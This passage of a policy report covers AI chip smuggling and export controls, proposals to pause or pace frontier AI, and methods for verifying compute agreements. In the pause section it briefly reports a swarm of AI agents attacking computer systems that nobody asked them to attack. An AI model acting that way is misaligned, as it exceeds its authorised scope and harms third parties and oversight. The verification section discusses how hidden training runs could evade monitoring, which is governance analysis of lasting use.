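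There is little sign so far that licensed sales are keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, as supporters hoped they would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the policy did not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own. The United States had led the restriction but loosened it in pursuit of other goals, as it did with the nuclear trade rules when India was exempted.

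### Chips used abroad

Chinese developers can train models on chips they rent in foreign data centres, without importing them. The rules generally allowed this until November 2026. The Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. By early 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was calling rented access "a path of least resistance".

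The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export licences, changed this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there may end up in China.

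The bureau also made claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". The legality of some past renting is now in dispute, much as the legality of home wine-making was under Prohibition.

Chips bought by Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries are a harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that these purchases have needed a licence since November 2023. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide chip sales, and for a year this gave subsidiaries an opening to buy chips. Nobody has published a count of the chips they bought then, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip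 Shipments to Chinese Firms*. If the licence requirement was in force throughout, the sales come close to *tolerated noncompliance*, although it is unclear how much officials knew about them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

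Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. It discounts these for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if 150,000 remain after the discounts and investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if they have found 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they have found only 10 per cent. These rough figures are close to Epoch AI's own results for this method, and most of the range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

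The second estimate, about 700,000, is based on the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them. The Wickersham Commission reasoned similarly when it judged the scale of illegal distilling from the whisky on sale.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but neither rests on much evidence. Almost nine-tenths of the diverted or missing chips come from two cases. In one, prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing chips, roughly 50,000, may not all have gone to China.

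Other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, though customs statistics often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

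### Prosecutions and enforcement staff

American prosecutors have brought several large cases since mid-2025. Most of the charges are still unproven.

| Charges or plea announced | Defendants | Goods involved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people who ran ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s, by Epoch AI's count |
| November 2025 | Four people in a Florida case | 400 A100s that reached China |
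| December 2025 | Hao Global, Texas, and its owner, who pleaded guilty | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports |
| March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, and two others | $2.5 billion of servers |
| October 2026 | The owner of a technology company near Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers |

The March case, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is the largest by far. The indictment alleges that $510 million of the servers went to China in April and May 2025 alone. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged a further defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert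 U.S. Technology* (2026)). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports the October arrest.

The bureau's enforcement unit is small for this work. In fiscal year 2026, it had 299 positions, with 25 officers overseas, and $122 million to police all controlled exports, not only chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress that its enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The administration asked for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas, and $301 million for 2027. Leaving leads uninvestigated for lack of time is not quite the same as tolerating noncompliance, but it benefits smugglers in the same way.

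The bureau imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But the biggest recent settlements that Kessler listed involved chipmaking equipment and design software. Established companies with American assets are much easier to fine than the short-lived firms involved in many smuggling cases.

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a million dollars' worth can bring a profit of $500,000 to $1 million before other costs. By the earlier algebra, if the authorities catch and punish a quarter of smugglers, they must take away the profit and impose a further penalty at least three times as large to make smuggling not worthwhile on average. An individual may well consider a prison sentence that severe. But Epoch AI's detection rate includes cases that only journalists have reported, so the chance of punishment is lower than a quarter if its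 estimate is right.

### The evidence that the controls work

China has much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022 the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's customs data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. This share is higher partly because it includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

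China's domestic production has not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of America's. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up and that the United States should therefore keep the controls. Separate American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment have also contributed a good deal to China's weakness in chipmaking, so the chip rules deserve only part of the credit.

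Chinese buyers behave as though chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reached $2.8 million in November 2026. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would have kept the price closer to Nvidia's own.

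### The evidence that they do not

If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggling has increased the computing power inside China by about half. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the controls as "systematically circumvented". The amounts may also have grown since 2025. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling.

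Critics can also cite the performance of Chinese models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2026, after four years of controls, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

The short lag is compatible with a large shortage of chips. Developers learn from published research and from the outputs of rival models, so catching up takes less computing power than getting ahead. A shortage should limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it widens the lag. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although low prices in China probably explain part of that. No one knows how far Chinese models would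 trail without the controls.

The controls have therefore probably achieved their more modest aim of giving the United States more computing power than China. But they have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, and doing so would matter more for a pause. If 660,000 H100s ran together at full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, but a single company with a fiftieth of them could finish the same run in about three months.

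A pause might be violated less than the chip controls are. If China joined, its government would have promised to help enforce the pause, and chip dealers there could no longer advertise openly. But a government that decided to cheat could hide an AI project far better than a dealer who needs customers can hide sales.

### Checking where chips are

Export controls assume that someone can find out where a chip is and who is using it after the sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls themselves provide no means of doing so. The most developed proposal for locating chips relies on the speed of light:

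1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves little, because ordinary network delays could cause it. A chip that never responds would give inspectors a reason to visit, but the bureau's 25 overseas officers could not make many such visits. The method also fails if someone extracts the key.

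Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to locate its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks for exported chips. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a group of export control bills, some of them on advanced chips (Roll Call, 2026). The 2026 licensing rules still rely mainly on paperwork and on sellers checking their customers. Location checks would do little about chips already smuggled, since their owners have no reason to install new software.

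A chip's location does not show who is renting it. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing power, but the bill had not become law by early December. In November Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from outside China. On 30 November it said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify the identity and location of their users, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). These checks depend on companies that earn money from the customers they are checking. A treaty could go further, with chip registers and monitored data centres.

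## Whom the AI pause proposals would bind and whom they would exempt

Proposals to halt or slow frontier AI range from a treaty that could stop large training runs for decades to a rule that would make companies wait a few weeks before using a new model in their own research. None is law yet, and each would exempt some people or organizations.

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. *Superintelligence* means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to delay superintelligence, but its "Plan A" would let companies keep training models under a deal between the United States and China. The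 group published the plan in July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040*. Two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), later proposed limiting the share of compute that companies may spend on making models more capable, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a smaller slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for pacing, explicitly not a halt, and his November sequel outlined a US law.

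| Proposal or rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who may continue | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Member states, led by the United States and China | Training above 10^24 FLOP, research towards superintelligence, and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s | Users of existing models, makers of narrow AI, approved smaller projects | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
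| Plan A | The United States and China, later other countries | Models above a shared ceiling, and AI chips outside audited data centres | Existing AI companies | American and Chinese auditors | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
| Cap on research compute | AI companies | Spending more than 15 per cent of compute on capabilities | Customer service and safety research | An outside auditor | Legal liability for false reports, if lawmakers add it |
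| Amodei's principles | Frontier AI companies | Using a much stronger new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days | Model training, and AI research with older models | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside each company | Government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| State laws | Large frontier developers | Failing to publish safety frameworks or report incidents | Everyone | State officials and, in Illinois, auditors | Fines |

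### The treaty's thresholds

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and exempt smaller ones from both requirements. The upper limit is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), neither of which was the most capable model of 2025. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

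Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without inspection. If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for the approval rule, in about a week. The owner of a legal cluster could therefore evade that rule quite easily, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the outright ban begins.

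This holds only while training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what took 432 at the start, and 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10^25. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

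The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting only chips would let capabilities grow through better algorithms. The ban would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The two main enforcers would therefore also be the two states best able to cheat. Russia had a similar double role over Syria's chemical weapons, though it was protecting an ally rather than itself.

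The halt would last until conditions change, possibly for decades. Those conditions might include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. If governments adopt the second condition, the treaty would eventually create an AI producer exempt from its ban.

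### Plan A and the cap on research compute

Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep training and selling models, but only in data centres that auditors from both countries inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans while AIs at that level worked on alignment, and they would not allow superintelligence until 2040.

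Plan A would make AI research public, so companies could not keep their methods secret. Dozens of firms could then catch up with the leaders, and none would gain much by racing ahead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and let other countries check that it was doing so, with no world regulator.

Plan A is also designed to work despite some cheating. Its planners expect to locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and they assume that a government has hidden the rest and is using them for the most dangerous project it can manage. Most bans don't state how much cheating is acceptable. The ozone treaty, for example, had no agreed figure for how much secret CFC production could occur before the treaty failed.

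The cap on research compute would not need a foreign partner. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for research into better capabilities, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research. Under a cap, the company would move most of the first share to the other two uses. It would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company could still do more research by buying more chips, because the cap limits the share of compute used for research rather than the total amount.

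Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out several earlier options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest was a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The option they thought best in principle would replace fixed limits with a ceiling on risk, as estimated by independent assessors, and let any project below it continue. Their example ceiling was a 1 per cent risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster per month, which adds up to more than 11 per cent over a year. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, so this ceiling would allow more risk in a year than they would accept.

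### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei is most worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which companies use AI models to build the next generation of models. In his November essay, he proposes a 60-to-90-day waiting period before anyone may use a significantly more capable model for that purpose. A government agency could lengthen the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

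Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress. The first three rows below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

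| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | The company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks to AI that matches the best human AI researchers, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
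| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities compute | It starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting periods add so little delay because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a bit worse. The delay is longer for the second milestone, presumably because researchers have to wait before each new model can help build the next.

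Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same model of AI progress, so their result is a check on the calculation but not on its assumptions. Nobody has yet seen AI research become fully automated, and the true effect could be several times larger or smaller.

Lifland's assumption that the waiting period would apply to every improvement favours the policy, because Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release many small upgrades without triggering the wait, just as Nvidia designed chips to fit under the export limits. To prevent this, the rule would need to count all improvements since the last model that completed the full wait.

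In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish lags that apply only inside a company from lags that also cover its customers. If only the company has to wait, a rival could buy its model and use it for research before the company itself may. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a compute cap, which works immediately, and would ideally combine it with a lag.

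*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a footnoted passage in which Amodei calls his company's delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with an estimate that the pause delays the first dangerous system by only two or three days, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while hardly changing when somebody builds such a system. A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, but evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

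By these estimates, only the compute cap would gain close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September; none of the proposed waiting periods would. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year would probably not be enough.

### What already exists

The existing measures are much more modest. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They asked only that governments be able to slow AI if those governments later decide to, and did not propose a limit, a date or an exemption.

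On 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei notes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

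The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same $500 million threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

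These laws require companies to explain and report what they do, but they do not stop anyone from training a more capable model. California's compute threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. A developer whose largest training run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the Californian law, although that run would use fifty times the compute the treaty would allow.

Still, the laws could support a stricter rule. Larsen and Dean want companies to include their compute reports in the safety frameworks California already requires, so that a false report would have legal consequences. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says any federal law should be "primarily" a floor that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

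### Armies and intelligence agencies

Governments have often exempted their own projects. The 2014 pause on virus research, for example, included an exemption for work "urgently necessary" to national security. The main text of the MIRI proposal contains no such clause. Its limits apply to whole countries, and it names secret state-backed projects as one of the two main threats to the treaty. Plan A likewise treats a hidden military project as cheating. Neither text explains how a defence ministry would run its classified models in a data centre that a rival's auditors can enter, and governments would probably raise that question early in any negotiation.

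The domestic proposals have a wider gap because they regulate companies. Amodei's principles and the compute cap would not obviously cover a government-run laboratory. They would cover a company doing secret work for the Pentagon only if the evaluators and auditors had security clearances. California's law explicitly excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

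A classified project with a large share of a country's chips could do most of what a pause is meant to prevent. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows work on defences against chemical weapons, but limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous agents. None of the AI proposals sets a comparable limit for military research, because each either recognises no military exemption or does not address the question.

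### Safety research, small developers and existing models

Every proposal is meant to let safety research continue, but safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more capable. Under the compute cap, a job counts as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also serves safety. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition and that companies could misclassify jobs.

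One option from Lifland and colleagues works around the definition. A company would spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so if it secretly used that share to improve its models, it would be giving the improvement to its competitors. The permits for sacramental wine under Prohibition had no comparable safeguard. A drawback of publication is that foreign developers could use the results too.

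Thresholds exempt small developers. A threshold based on compute or chips measures something close to the danger. Revenue is a poorer guide, because a company can raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing. With revenue below $500 million, it would escape the main duties in California, although its models might be as capable as anyone's. Legislators presumably chose revenue to spare start-ups the paperwork, and so far the leading developers have been large businesses.

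The exemption for existing models may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their treaty should begin before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. They warned that after that point governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty that exempted existing models would leave some of the most useful tools for breaking it available to everyone.

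### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China halted too, the next country might take a couple of years. The draft treaty would therefore deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a non-member pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The comparison with past interventions against weapons programmes suggests that these means could include force. Countries that didn't join would make no commitments under the treaty but would still be subject to its enforcement. Israel, India and Pakistan, by contrast, stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept their weapons.

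Plan A relies more on rewards. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, though Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They may resent such a deal, as Arab governments resented a nonproliferation order in which Israel kept its nuclear weapons.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a less favourable case, in which some countries stay out and members cannot stop them. He recommends letting a member leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events require it. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members should be able to resume before an outsider overtakes them. He also assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, which would leave reputational damage as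 the main penalty for cheating. Assad's government suffered roughly that penalty when it lost its vote at the OPCW, and it kept its hidden weapons.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a narrower pause, on their cryptography research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, by using AI, in the methods that keep data secret.

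On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies may have declined the request, or they may still have been discussing it.

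As reported, the request would exempt one producer, and the NSA, an intelligence agency with its own use for the results, would oversee the exempt work. The NSA has a good reason to keep such discoveries from criminals and rival states, but it could also gain by knowing about weaknesses that nobody else has repaired. The closest parallel among the cases so far is the NIH, which both funded virus research and decided which of it was too dangerous.

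The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, opposed slowing the research and argued for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are close to finding the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would fix them.

### Is a full pause feasible?

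Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei thinks a slowdown has become more useful. In 2023, when the idea of a pause first attracted wide attention, he saw little that researchers could have done with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the problems that mattered. Current models do show them, and he was particularly alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

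The AI Futures Project accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international deal. He thinks American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

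A domestic pause looks feasible in practice. Lifland and colleagues believe the government could order one with almost no preparation, since auditors would only have to check that companies were using their chips to serve customers. But the employees' statement, which Amodei signed, says the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Both may be right, because checking a handful of American companies is much easier than checking China.

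The objection about authoritarian states is stronger, but its force depends on how much the United States would lose by pausing. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. That advantage depends partly on export controls that smugglers already evade. Leicht (2026) thinks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains that "no one knows what that means".

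Whether China would join is the hardest part to judge. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' view that a verified tie would suit China, because it is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" China's progress to encourage a mutual deal. These views are compatible, but they pose a problem for Amodei's plan, which seeks Chinese cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls that hold China back. China has little reason to help preserve an American lead unless it fears the technology more than losing.

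The rest of the disagreement depends on Amodei's third reason, that companies can build AI safely. If a year or two of extra safety work is enough, the United States could perhaps take that time without China. If the work takes a decade, slowing American companies alone will not provide enough time. Nobody has shown how long it will take. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind, which would leave Anthropic to judge the safety of its own product, although he also wants the government to have the power to block a model.

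## Could a hidden AI project be found in time

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would want proof that the other had stopped. In one respect AI is easier to check than germ warfare, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make and that use a lot of electricity. But from outside, a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one serving customers, and the finished model is a file its owner can copy.

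*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared data centres are used as their owners say and checking that nobody has undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to declared sites, but they expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

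### The methods and how ready they are

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production records | New chips that never reach a registered data centre | Possible now |
| Inspections of declared data centres | Chips that are missing or that the owner did not declare | Possible now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Satellites and power records | Undeclared data centres | Satellites work now for large sites; power records give only a rough indication |
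| Checks on what chips are doing | Forbidden training inside a declared data centre | Partly works with cooperative owners; years of development for hostile ones |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret purchases, hiring and communications | In use now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that staff know about | Possible now, with some preparation |

Production records are feasible because so few companies carry out the key steps in the supply chain. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips, with a documented chain of custody and audits of the supply chain. If a factory recorded 1,000 chips leaving and the buyer's data centre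 recorded 900 arriving, inspectors would know to look for the other 100. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today, partly because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

A new register would not cover the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to small but known firms. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

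*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes checks that inspectors could begin as soon as governments let them in. They could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. They could also restrict the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might keep fast links to each other but have only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the data that chips need to exchange quickly during a large training run.

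Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect undeclared sites only if they use at least about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. It looked only for large facilities, so a government with spy satellites and search warrants should find a much larger share.

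Electricity records can point to smaller sites. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can use power in much the same way, and nobody has published a rate of false alarms. Suppose a country had 10,000 buildings with a large enough power supply. If the method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have about 100 false alarms to check, perhaps to find a single hidden AI project.

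### Checking what a chip is doing

The least mature methods check what chips are being used for. Ansari reports that software using signals such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The data centres in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who wants to mislead it.

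Baker and colleagues describe devices that inspectors could attach to the chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would compare both with the job the owner had declared, and would rerun samples of the work in a small data centre that both sides trusted. The owner would try to account for so much chip time that too little was left for a forbidden run.

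The margin for error is small. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and if training achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100s do about 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month. If the owner could not account for a tenth of that work, the gap could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

A chip could also count its own operations in a way that its owner cannot alter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor that could sit beside existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one in under two years. As of April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering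 as having no working prototype.

### People who know about a project

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work the methods that need the least preparation. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's permission, though other governments may doubt what they report. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

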